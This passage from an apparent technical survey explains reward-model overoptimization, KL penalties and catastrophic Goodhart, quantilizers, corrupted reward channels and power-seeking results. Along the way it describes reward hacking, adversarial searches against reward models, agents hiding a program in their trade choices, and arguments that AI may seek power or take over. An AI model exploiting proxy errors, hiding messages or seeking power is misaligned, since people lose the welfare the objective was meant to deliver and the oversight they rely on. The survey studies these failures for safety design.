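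In the example, the steepest rate is 0.75, which the agent achieves until it stops using C. The rate then drops to 0.14. With θ at 60°, the threshold is 0.65, so the agent stops optimizing at that point, where welfare is 0.56. The rule would let it continue only if θ were below about 11°.

The rule thus prevents any loss below baseline when the baseline is the starting policy, but regret can still be large. In the example, regret is 0.44, because people would be best off if the agent always chose B. Karwowski and colleagues also prove a limit on the remaining regret, but in this example the limit is about 0.90 out of a possible 1. The rule also sacrifices welfare if the proxy is right. If the proxy column gave the true welfare, the agent would stop at 0.91 when it could have reached 1.

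Karwowski and colleagues measured how often such declines occur in simulations of small artificial environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 cells, branching trees and randomly generated worlds. In each environment they drew two random reward functions, treated one as true, and mixed in increasing amounts of the other to make less and less accurate proxies. They optimized each proxy at many strengths. True reward fell from its peak in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The declines were less severe for agents that gave little weight to later rewards.

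The stopping rule prevented all of these declines, but it also reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the rule mainly for tasks in which avoiding a decline is essential.

The stopping rule is hard to apply outside such simulations. Computing the exact steepest path was infeasible even in these environments, so Karwowski and colleagues approximated it with standard training methods. Occupancy measures are also hard to estimate in large environments. The greatest difficulty is knowing θ. A designer who wrongly believed that the angle in the example was at most 10° would let the agent continue until welfare fell to 0.20, the same result as without a rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount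 of training data or from expert judgments of true reward. They also suggest using the stopping point as a signal to collect more information about what people want, which might reduce θ and allow the agent to continue.

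## Penalties for departing from a base policy when reward errors have heavy tails

Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule requires a limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, which developers of language models do not know. A common safeguard for these models does not require this limit. While training a model to score well on a reward model, developers subtract a penalty from its score for departing from its original behaviour, the base policy. The reward model was trained on answers much like the base policy's, so it should be fairly accurate as long as the trained model stays close to that policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this safeguard can fail completely if extremely large errors in the reward model are not rare enough.

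### The KL penalty

The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence from the base policy. This divergence is the logarithm of the factor by which training changed an answer's probability, averaged over the answers the trained model gives. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. If training raises the probability of one answer from 1% to 50% and the other answers keep their relative frequencies, the divergence is about 1.6 nats, or 2.33 bits, the same as for the two weighted coins in Marklund and colleagues' theorem.

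Training maximizes the average proxy value minus a penalty of β times the divergence. The solution is again the Boltzmann optimizer, with strength 1/β. Developers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target, so the penalty acts roughly like a fixed budget for divergence.

### How rare errors get past the penalty

The proxy is true welfare plus an error. Suppose the error exceeds one million with probability 10⁻¹² under the base policy. A new policy produces such outputs one time in a thousand and otherwise behaves like the base policy. The average proxy value rises by about 1,000 or more, but the divergence is 0.001 × ln(10⁹) + 0.999 × ln(0.999), or about 0.02 nats. The penalty would deter this policy only if its coefficient β were above about 50,000.

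Whether a policy can gain a large reward for a small penalty depends on the tail of the error, or how quickly the probability that the error exceeds *x* falls as *x* grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability eventually falls more slowly than e^(−*tx*) for every positive *t*. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while the normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. In every row of the table, the new policy's error exceeds *x* with probability 1,000/*x*, so the policy gains about 1,000 or more on average.

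| Error exceeds *x* | Frequency under the new policy | KL cost if the base probability is 1/*x*² | KL cost if the base probability is e^(−*x*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1 million | 0.000027 | 1,000 |
| 1 trillion | 1 in 1 billion | 0.000000034 | 1,000 |

The penalty is roughly the error's new frequency times the logarithm of the ratio of its new frequency to its old one. With the power law, the logarithm grows slowly while the new frequency falls as 1/*x*, so the penalty approaches zero. With the exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to *x*, which cancels the fall in frequency and keeps the penalty roughly constant.

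Kwa and colleagues' first theorem generalizes the power-law column. For any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small divergence from the first. Their second theorem shows that when tails are light, a limited divergence allows only a limited rise in the mean, and the rise approaches zero as the divergence does. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ can rise by at most σ√(2*K*), where *K* is the divergence. At 0.02 nats, this limit is 0.2 standard deviations.

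A third theorem extends the first to language models, which choose one token at a time. The proof reweights whole texts by their reward and then works out the next-token probabilities that produce the new distribution. If the error is heavy-tailed and welfare is light-tailed, the proxy value of some policies can therefore rise without limit while their divergence approaches zero. By the second theorem, their average welfare rises no higher than the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

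The effect is much weaker when the tail is only somewhat heavier than exponential. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which values exceed *x* with probability e^(−√*x*). A selector takes the highest of *n* samples with probability 1/ln *n* and a random one otherwise. With a million samples, it gains about 15 and diverges from the base policy by 0.74 nats. With a trillion, it gains about 29 and diverges by 0.84 nats.

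These theorems show that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. A run that samples ten million answers has a 1 in 100,000 chance of seeing an output with a base probability of 10⁻¹², although a search that moves towards higher scores step by step might still reach one. Kwa and colleagues point out that under a plain penalty, training may keep accepting more divergence for more reward, and welfare may then rise too. They consider failure more likely under a fixed limit on divergence. If welfare is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a limit of 0.02 nats allows a policy to raise welfare, and the proxy with it, by 0.2. Using the same divergence to make rare reward errors more frequent raises the proxy by 1,000, so an agent that maximizes the proxy has little reason to use it to improve welfare.

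### Light tails help only if errors are independent of welfare

The fourth theorem is more encouraging. If welfare and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and welfare has no upper limit, average welfare rises without limit as β approaches zero. The Boltzmann optimizer's multiplier, e^(proxy/β), is the product of e^(welfare/β) and e^(error/β). Because the error is independent of welfare, the second factor does not affect the distribution of welfare, so average welfare rises as it would if the proxy had no error.

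Part of the divergence budget still goes to raising the error instead of welfare. Suppose welfare and the error are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. A budget of 10 nats then raises the proxy by 10, of which 8 is error and 2 is welfare. With a perfect proxy, the same budget would raise welfare by about 4.5.

Heavy-tailed errors have a similar effect on an agent that faces no penalty and picks at random among outputs with a proxy value above a threshold. Suppose welfare is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and an independent error exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*². A threshold of 10 raises average welfare by about 0.2, but a threshold of 100 raises it by only about 0.02, because nearly every output above the higher threshold has a huge error.

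Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. They show with an example that an unbiased, light-tailed error is not enough. Welfare is again normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is zero when welfare lies outside the interval from −1 to 1, and normal with a standard deviation of 2 when welfare lies inside it. An output with a proxy value above 10 then almost certainly has mediocre welfare and a large error, because a welfare above 10 is far rarer. As the threshold rises, average welfare approaches 1 and stays there. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but outputs with welfare close to 1 need the smallest errors to pass and eventually crowd out the rest.)

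### Failing to gain and losing

Catastrophic Goodhart means that people gain nothing from optimization, not that they end up worse off than under the base policy. In the example with the million-point errors, the new policy differs from the base policy in one case per thousand. If welfare is bounded, average welfare can therefore fall by at most a thousandth of the welfare range, which would happen if the new policy replaced the best possible output with the worst in each of those cases.

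The argument works for any two policies. Let δ be their total variation distance, which is the share of probability one has to move to turn one distribution of outputs into the other. Moving that share lowers average welfare by at most δ times the welfare range. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits δ to √(*K*/2), where *K* is the KL divergence. Therefore:

loss below baseline ≤ welfare range × √(*K*/2)

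The baseline here is the base policy's average welfare. The bound holds for every proxy, no matter how heavy the tails of its errors are, but it is often very loose. At 0.02 nats it allows a loss of 10% of the range, which is 100 times the true maximum in the example. From 2 nats upwards it allows a loss of the whole range.

A tighter limit applies to a particular disaster that the base policy almost never causes. The divergence between two policies is at least as large as the divergence between two weighted coins whose chances of landing heads equal the probabilities of the disaster under each policy. The last column of the table applies this inequality to a disaster with a probability of 10⁻¹² under the base policy.

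| Divergence from the base policy | Largest loss under Pinsker's inequality | Highest possible probability of the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 nats | 10% of the range | 0.1% |
| 1 nat | 71% of the range | 4% |
| 10 nats | the whole range | 39% |

A policy whose KL divergence from the base policy is limited to 10 nats can still raise the probability of a disaster from one in a trillion to about 39%. A quantilizer avoids this by limiting how much more likely any output can become than it was under the base policy.

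Pinsker's bound doesn't limit the loss of average welfare if welfare has no lower limit. If the outputs with million-point errors also had a welfare of minus one million, the new policy would lower average welfare by about 1,000 with the same divergence of 0.02 nats. Kwa and colleagues' first theorem applies to losses as well as gains, so if welfare has a heavy lower tail, the loss can be arbitrarily large even when the divergence is arbitrarily small.

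### Many decisions

A small divergence per decision also gives little protection when an agent makes many decisions, because the divergences add up. Over 1,000 independent decisions, the policy in the example accumulates about 20 nats. If a single bad output does irreversible damage, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one, which is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. If the losses are reversible but add up, the total grows in proportion to the number of decisions.

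*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which a language model played a teacher and earned reward when a student's replies had positive sentiment. The student was the base model, Mixtral, and each conversation lasted 256 tokens. When the teacher's total divergence from the base model was limited to 20 nats per conversation, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The teacher used most of its divergence budget on the first few silences, after which the base model predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no divergence. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty replies were at least as frequent, even though the average divergence per token was lower. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the untrained model's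 conversations as better 89% of the time.

A further problem is that the base policy only imitates people whom the developers trust. If those people would never do something but the imitation gives it a 1% chance, a policy can do it 1% of the time without departing from the imitation at all. Cohen and colleagues prove that this gap between the imitation and the people is hard to close for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs all computable hypotheses about how people behave and favours short ones. For every hypothesis, there is a slightly longer one on which people behave the same way until some unprecedented event and then maximize the proxy. No data from before the event can distinguish the two. If the addition takes 30 bits to describe, an agent can switch to maximizing the proxy after the event with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most 21 nats, no matter how long it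 continues or how careful the people were. Real language models are not ideal Bayesian imitators, and Cohen and colleagues consider today's systems too weak to show the full failure.

### The tails of actual reward models

Developers cannot observe a reward model's errors directly, so Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of its scores, which would normally be heavy if the errors were heavy-tailed. They tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters. The OpenAssistant model's scores for random token sequences were close to normally distributed, as were Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores for 30,000 random sequences were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

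Random samples reveal little about extremely rare outputs, so Kwa and colleagues also used a method for attacking language models to search for texts that Starling scored highly. A policy that produced the best text they found 1% of the time would depart from the Llama model by about 13 nats but raise the average score by less than 0.03. This is evidence against catastrophic Goodhart with Starling, but a stronger search might have found texts that raise the average score more for the same departure.

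Newer experiments by Zhang, Li and colleagues are less reassuring. They agree that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, but they found a heavier upper tail when they trained a policy to attack one with meaningless token patterns. Under a KL penalty, the score from the attacked reward model kept rising, while the score from a second reward model rose and then fell. The same happened when they made the tails heavier by raising a proxy's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power.

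They propose replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability much more heavily. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is ln(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, meaning the squared relative change in each output's probability, averaged over the base policy's outputs. In the example with the million-point errors, this Rényi divergence is 13.8, while the KL divergence is 0.02. With the Rényi penalty, the second reward model's score levelled off instead of falling. Their theorem limits how far the proxy can rise but doesn't limit how far welfare can fall. However, limiting χ² does limit the welfare loss, because average welfare can fall by at most √χ² times its standard deviation under the base policy.

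### Measured overoptimization

Researchers had measured the rise and fall of true reward before these theorems appeared. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges, and its score, called the gold score, served as true welfare. Gao and colleagues trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its choices. They optimized against each proxy either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-*n* sampling, which takes the highest-scoring of *n* answers. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, these formulas fitted the change in the gold score:

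best-of-*n*: *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β ln *d*)

The constants α and β depend on the method and on the proxy's size and training data, and β here is not the penalty strength. The divergence of best-of-*n* is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to 1,000 answers and then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

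The formulas also give the divergence beyond which optimization pushes the gold score below its starting level. This is four times the divergence at which the score peaks for best-of-*n*, and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also needed far more divergence than best-of-*n* for a similar effect, so a safe divergence budget for one method is little help in setting one for the other.

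In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. It only made training settle earlier, much like early stopping, though they warn that this may depend on training settings. A penalty can still be better than unrestrained training. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on an ordinary reward model performed much better with the penalty, while those trained on a reward model designed not to overrate unfamiliar answers performed better without it.

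The decline in the gold score is hard to explain if errors are light-tailed and independent of welfare, because Kwa and colleagues' fourth theorem implies that welfare should then keep rising. They think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on welfare, so that features that earn undeserved reward also make answers worse. Another possibility is that the reward models in the 2022 experiments had heavier tails than the open ones they tested. The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on human preferences, with quality measured by GPT-4's judgments.

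The 2022 measurements did not show how the peak gold score depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this curve fitted barely better than the plain logarithm, but both fitted far better than a square root or a straight line.

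Their theory explains the slow growth. If the rewards of different answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the gain from *M* comparisons and a divergence of *K* is at most the smaller of σ√(2*K*) and σ√(2 ln(1 + 2*pM*)), where *p* is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and *p* at 0.01, the second limit becomes the smaller one at a divergence of about 8.7 nats. Beyond that, more divergence cannot raise the limit on welfare, but it can still raise the proxy. Ten times as many comparisons would raise that threshold by only 2.3 nats.

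## Satisficers and quantilizers: agents that do not maximize

A KL penalty limits how far an agent departs from its base policy on average, but the agent can still make one rare disaster enormously more likely. A satisficer accepts an option whose proxy value is good enough instead of looking for the highest, and a quantilizer draws at random from the options with better proxy values.

### Why a threshold gives no bound

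A satisficer accepts any option whose proxy value reaches a set threshold. Suppose an agent has four options, and the proxy values are accurate for all but option A, whose value is badly wrong.

| Option | Proxy | True welfare | Frequency under the base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −90 | 0.1% |
| B | 8 | 8 | 4.9% |
| C | 6 | 6 | 15% |
| D | 3 | 3 | 80% |

With a threshold of 6, the satisficer may choose A, B or C. A maximizer chooses A, so the worst case is the same for both agents. Lowering the threshold adds options without excluding A, and raising it above 8 leaves only A. The outcome depends on how the satisficer picks among acceptable options, which the definition doesn't specify. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) also objects that a satisficer might build a maximizer to do its work, because maximizing is a very effective way to reach a threshold.

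Some researchers have proposed agents that aim at a target instead of a minimum. *Quantilization*, an online index of work on the subject, lists a 2023 project on AI that "satisfies without overdoing it" and a 2024 series on aspiration-based designs. In the example, a target range from 5 to 9 excludes A, but it would include A if A's proxy value were 7. A range therefore protects only against errors that push the proxy value above the range. A target for the average proxy value protects even less, because an agent told to average 6 can always choose C, but it can also choose A 43% of the time and D otherwise.

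### Drawing from the best fraction of a base policy

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design with a guarantee in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer ranks the base policy's options by the proxy, keeps the top-ranked options that together make up a fraction *q* of the base policy's probability, and picks one of them at random in proportion to that probability.

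When *q* is 0.1, the agent keeps the top 10% of the base policy's probability. A and B account for 5 percentage points, so it also keeps 5 of C's 15 points. Dividing by 0.1 gives new probabilities of 1% for A, 49% for B and 50% for C. Average welfare rises from 3.60 under the base policy to 6.02. When *q* is 1, the quantilizer is the same as the base policy, and as *q* approaches zero it becomes a maximizer over everything the base policy might do.

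Taylor's theorem concerns a cost function *c*, which can be any function that is never negative. The designer does not have to know it. The quantilizer's average cost is at most 1/*q* times the base policy's. The proof takes one line. If *P*(*a*) is the base policy's probability of option *a* and *Q*(*a*) the quantilizer's, then *Q*(*a*) is never more than *P*(*a*)/*q*, so

Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ Σ (*P*(*a*)/*q*)*c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) Σ *P*(*a*)*c*(*a*)

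In the example, let the cost be the amount by which the proxy overstates welfare, which is 100 for A and zero for the others. The average cost is 0.1 under the base policy and 1 under the quantilizer. The increase is exactly tenfold because A lies entirely within the top tenth.

The theorem also limits how far welfare can fall below the base policy's. If the proxy never understates welfare, this loss is at most (1/*q* − 1) times the base policy's average cost, minus the quantilizer's gain on the proxy.

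For a single disaster, the cost can be set to 1 if it happens and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost is the disaster's probability. If the base policy causes the disaster once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 causes it at most once in 10,000. This limit is much tighter than the one a KL budget gives. A quantilizer with *q* at about 1/22,000 diverges from the base policy by at most 10 nats and can raise the probability of a one-in-a-trillion disaster to at most about 1 in 45 million, whereas a KL budget of 10 nats allows 39%.

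### Why no other rule does better under the same limit

The quantilizer has the highest average proxy value of any rule that keeps average cost within 1/*q* times the base policy's for every non-negative cost function. If a rule chose some option more than 1/*q* times as often as the base policy does, it would exceed this limit under a cost function that is positive only for that option. So a rule within the limit must choose each option *a* with probability at most *P*(*a*)/*q*. The quantilizer gets the most proxy value under these caps because it fills the option with the highest proxy value up to its cap, then the next highest, until the probabilities add up to 1.

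Best-of-*n* sampling, used in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, has a similar guarantee. The harm from the sample it picks cannot exceed the total harm from all *n* samples, so its average harm is at most *n* times the base policy's. For the best of 100 samples, that limit is 100 times, the same as for a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01. If no two options tie on the objective being optimized, the best of 100 samples ranks on average about 1% from the top of the base policy's distribution, compared with 0.5% for the quantilizer's choice.

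### Choosing *q*

Lowering *q* never reduces the proxy value, but it may reduce true welfare. The table shows average welfare in the example for two possible levels of harm from option A.

| *q* | Average proxy | Welfare if A costs 100 | Welfare if A costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | 3.70 | 3.60 | 2.70 |
| 0.1 | 7.02 | 6.02 | −2.98 |
| 0.05 | 8.04 | 6.04 | −11.96 |
| 0.01 | 8.20 | −1.80 | −91.80 |
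| 0.001 | 10.00 | −90.00 | −990.00 |

If A causes a loss of 100, the best *q* in the table is 0.05. If it causes a loss of 1,000, the designer should use the base policy unchanged. *Embedded Agency* (2019) sets *q* by dividing the base policy's average overestimate by the largest average overestimate the designer is willing to accept. With an average of 0.1 and a tolerance of 1, *q* is 0.1. But the designer has to estimate the base policy's average, which in cases like this one comes entirely from a rare, large error. A sample of 1,000 choices by the base policy has a 37% chance of not containing A, in which case the estimate is zero and any *q* looks safe.

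*Embedded Agency* calls quantilization risky because lowering *q* seems to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly all at once. In the example, lowering *q* from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the proxy slightly but reduces welfare from 6.04 to −1.80.

### When the proxy also underrates some options

The theorem requires that costs are never negative. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, studied what happens without this condition. Suppose half the base policy's options are 100 better than their proxy value and half are 100 worse. The errors average zero, so the base policy looks safe. If the worse half also scores higher on the proxy, a quantilizer with *q* at 0.5 picks only from that half, and welfare is always 100 below the proxy value.

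If the proxy can underrate an option by at most *u*, there is still a guarantee, but the guaranteed welfare is lower by a further *u*(1 − *q*)/*q*, which is 9 when *u* is 1 and *q* is 0.1. Carey proves that if errors have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation of the base policy has any guarantee. This is a serious restriction for an agent with wide influence, since ordinary actions can have very good or very bad distant effects that mostly cancel out on average. MIRI lists such cases among the known weaknesses of quantilizers.

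Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using human demonstrations as the base policy and training each agent to imitate only the demonstrations with the highest proxy values. In one task, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward, but the proxy measured how far it leaned forward. In another, a car had to reach a finish line, but the proxy rewarded it for being further to the right. In the third, a pinball game, a player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want.

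In all three tasks, agents trained to maximize the proxy exploited it and earned less true reward than the quantilizers, and little overall. For the hopping robot, the quantilizer that imitated the top 1% of demonstrations did substantially better than plain imitation, but quantilizers with a larger *q* barely improved on it. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation, even in pinball, the only task in which the guarantee applied. The paper's abstract says that quantilization outperforms the baselines, but its results support this only for the maximizers. These results do not contradict the theorem, which assumes that the agent can sample from the base policy exactly, because these agents learned an approximation from a limited number of demonstrations.

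### Many decisions

Small risks add up over many decisions for a quantilizer, as they do under a KL penalty. If each decision carries the maximum risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one disaster over 10,000 independent decisions is about 63%, compared with about 1% under the base policy. The theorem still holds, since the expected number of disasters rises exactly a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1. To keep the overall chance near 1%, a designer would have to use the base policy unchanged or find a base policy with fewer disasters.

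The limit can fail for harms that require a combination of decisions if the agent quantilizes each decision separately. Suppose a disaster requires two unusual choices in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the base policy, so that the base policy makes both once in a million times. With *q* at 0.01, such an agent can make each choice 1 time in 10 and both 1 time in 100, which is 10,000 times as often as the base policy. If it quantilizes the two decisions as a single plan, it makes both choices at most 1 time in 10,000.

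The difference between the two methods becomes extreme over many decisions. Suppose a trading agent buys or sells one share every minute, and its base policy is a coin flip. Quantilizing each trade with *q* at 0.5 lets the agent choose whether to buy or sell every time. Over a million trades, it could encode any message, including a harmful program that another computer might run, even though each trade was only twice as likely as under the base policy.

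Quantilizing the whole sequence as one plan avoids this but loses most of the benefit. With *q* at 0.01, the agent can use only about 6.6 bits of selection across all its decisions. Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) instead assumes that costs are independent across decisions, which is false for the trading agent. Under that assumption, a quantilizing policy for a task with many steps needs to depend only on the current state and the time, and an algorithm can find it with a reasonable amount of computation.

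### Corrupted reward channels

Taylor's guarantee is relative to a base policy. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a limit that depends on how many states have a false reward. In its model, the agent sees a reward signal in every state, but in some states the signal is corrupt, meaning that it differs from the true reward. For example, a household robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

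"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves a "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that an agent whose observed rewards may be corrupted needs some assumption about the corruption. If the true reward and the corruption can take any form, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world in which true rewards between 0 and 1 are reversed, so that 0.2 becomes 0.8, but the agent observes the same signals. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both. Suppose one world gives a true reward of 1 for baking cakes and 0 for showering, and the mirror world does the opposite. A robot that bakes 70% of the time averages 0.7 in the first world and 0.3 in the second. No split of its time averages more than 0.5 in both.

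Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that at most *m* of *N* states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are plentiful. Plentiful means that, for any *x* between 0 and 1, at most a fraction *x* of the states have a true reward below *x*. An agent that maximizes the signal can still settle in a corrupt state forever, with a regret close to 1 per step. An agent that treats the signal only as evidence about the true reward can fail just as badly, because it also ends up preferring one state and may be unable to tell that the signal there is false.

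Their quantilizing agent visits every state, then picks one at random from all those whose signal reaches a threshold, and stays there. This is a satisficer with a rule for choosing among acceptable states, and it amounts to a quantilizer whose base policy treats all states equally. With the threshold at 1 − √(*m*/*N*), the regret per step in the long run satisfies

regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √(*m*/*N*))²

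If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97 and at least 32 states reach it. The agent picks the corrupt one at most about 3% of the time and otherwise earns at least 0.97, so its regret is at most about 0.06. The bound on regret rises to 0.19 with 10 corrupt states and 0.53 with 100.

How often a randomizing agent ends up in a corrupt state depends on whether it randomizes over actions or over states. Suppose one action leads to a good state and 99 actions lead to the same corrupt one. An agent that picks an action uniformly at random ends up in the corrupt state 99% of the time, while one that picks between the two states uniformly at random ends up there half the time.

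Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile gave a signal of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles gave 0.9, and the empty tiles gave 0.1. Each agent ran 100 times, for a million steps each time. Q-learning is a standard method for learning to maximize reward, and its softmax version chooses actions more randomly. The table shows the average true reward per step.

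| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilizing, threshold 0.2 | Quantilizing, threshold 0.5 | Quantilizing, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

With four goal tiles, an even draw from the five tiles above the threshold would give 0.72, close to the measured values. With one goal tile, an even draw would give 0.45, but the agents earned less, especially at the highest threshold. Results varied widely between runs. The grid also violates the assumption that good states are plentiful, so the formula doesn't apply to it. The paper describes a more general version of the agent for tasks in which it cannot stay in one rewarding state, but this version's guarantee can be much weaker, and it is too demanding to use in practice.

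Better information can remove the problem instead of limiting it. If the agent can learn about a state's reward from other states, it can compare reports. For example, it could ask a person in the kitchen whether showering is useful. If reports from at most *m* states are false, a majority vote among more than 2*m* reports on the same state is right, and regret per step approaches zero over time.

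### Where the base policy comes from

A uniform choice among states makes sense in a small grid, but a random sequence of actions in the real world mostly achieves nothing. The usual proposal is to weight each action by how likely a person would be to take it. The guarantee then holds only relative to the developers' model of human behaviour. If the model gives a 1% chance to something that trusted people would never do, a quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 can do it every time. Cohen and colleagues argue that such errors in the model are hard to rule out.

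Human behaviour also limits how useful a quantilizer can be. To reliably choose a solution that people would produce once in a billion attempts, it needs a *q* of roughly one in a billion. The limit on average harm is then a billion times the base policy's average, which gives no protection unless that average is extraordinarily small. Quantilizers are therefore better suited to tasks that people sometimes do well than to tasks far beyond them.

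### Whether a quantilizer would build a maximizer

*Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its decision rule when it improves itself or builds new agents. In 2015, MIRI had considered the narrower worry that an agent would hand its decisions to a maximizer, and argued that a quantilizer can potentially avoid this even though a satisficer might not. Maximizing is not necessarily a good way to quantilize, and the agent will not delegate to a maximizer if doing so is very unlikely under the base policy.

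The theorem supports this argument, provided that the cost of an action includes everything a successor goes on to do. If the base policy would build a dangerous maximizer once in a billion decisions, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 does so at most once in 10 million. But if the base policy imitates people who develop AI, building a powerful optimizer may not be rare. If the base policy would build a dangerous one once in 1,000 decisions, the limit for the quantilizer is 10%.

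### Whether non-maximizing agents seek power

Agents with very different goals may all benefit from staying in operation and keeping their options open. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that this tendency does not depend on maximizing. Their example is a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man with three outcomes, in which the player dies to a ghost, survives and reaches a cherry, or survives and reaches an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. A maximizer chooses death in two of them and survival in four.

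The general condition is that the agent is retargetable, meaning that rearranging its utilities can redirect its choices. Suppose each set of utilities that makes the agent favour death has *n* rearrangements that make it favour survival, and no two such sets share any of these rearrangements. Then at least *n* times as many sets of utilities make the agent favour survival as make it favour death. The argument does not require the agent to choose the best option.

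Satisficers and quantilizers can meet the condition too. A satisficer that accepts utilities of at least 5 and chooses evenly among acceptable outcomes is equally likely to die or survive in four of the six orders, and always survives in the other two. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.5 and a base policy that treats all three outcomes equally is more likely to survive in four orders and more likely to die in two, the same split as for the maximizer. The imbalance grows as more outcomes become available to the living. With 99 fruits, a maximizer would choose survival under 99 sets of utilities for every one under which it chose death.

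The result counts possible utilities without weighting them by how likely designers are to choose them. It also does not measure how much harm an agent does with the power it gains. Turner and Tadepalli only speculate that such agents would take power from humans, but Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, predicts that most possible objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world.

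For a quantilizer, the tendency also depends on the base policy. If the base policy ended in death 98% of the time and reached each fruit 1% of the time, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would survive at most 20% of the time, whatever its utilities. A quantilizer whose base policy imitates people who almost never try to seize control therefore has a limited chance of trying. The limit is much weaker for ordinary ways of gaining power, such as earning money and winning influence, because people do these things often.

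## Pessimistic agents, requests for help and penalties on side effects

A quantilizer limits the risk of each decision relative to a base policy, so the risk adds up over many decisions. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents an agent with a limit on its chance of causing a particular disaster over its entire lifetime, even if nobody has described the disaster to it. The agent plans for the worst of the worlds it considers plausible. When that worst case looks poor, it tends to hand the decision to a mentor, which may be a person or a policy already known to be safe.

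### Planning for the worst plausible world

The agent starts with a set of world models, each of which assigns probabilities to the next observation and reward after any history. It updates its probability for each model by Bayes' rule and goes through four steps before each action.

1. It lists the models from the most probable down until their total probability exceeds a fraction β, which sets how pessimistic the agent is.
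2. It calculates the expected discounted reward of each plan under every listed model and picks the plan whose lowest figure is highest. That figure is the pessimistic value.
3. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and calculates what the mentor would earn in that world.
4. It defers if the mentor's figure exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero.

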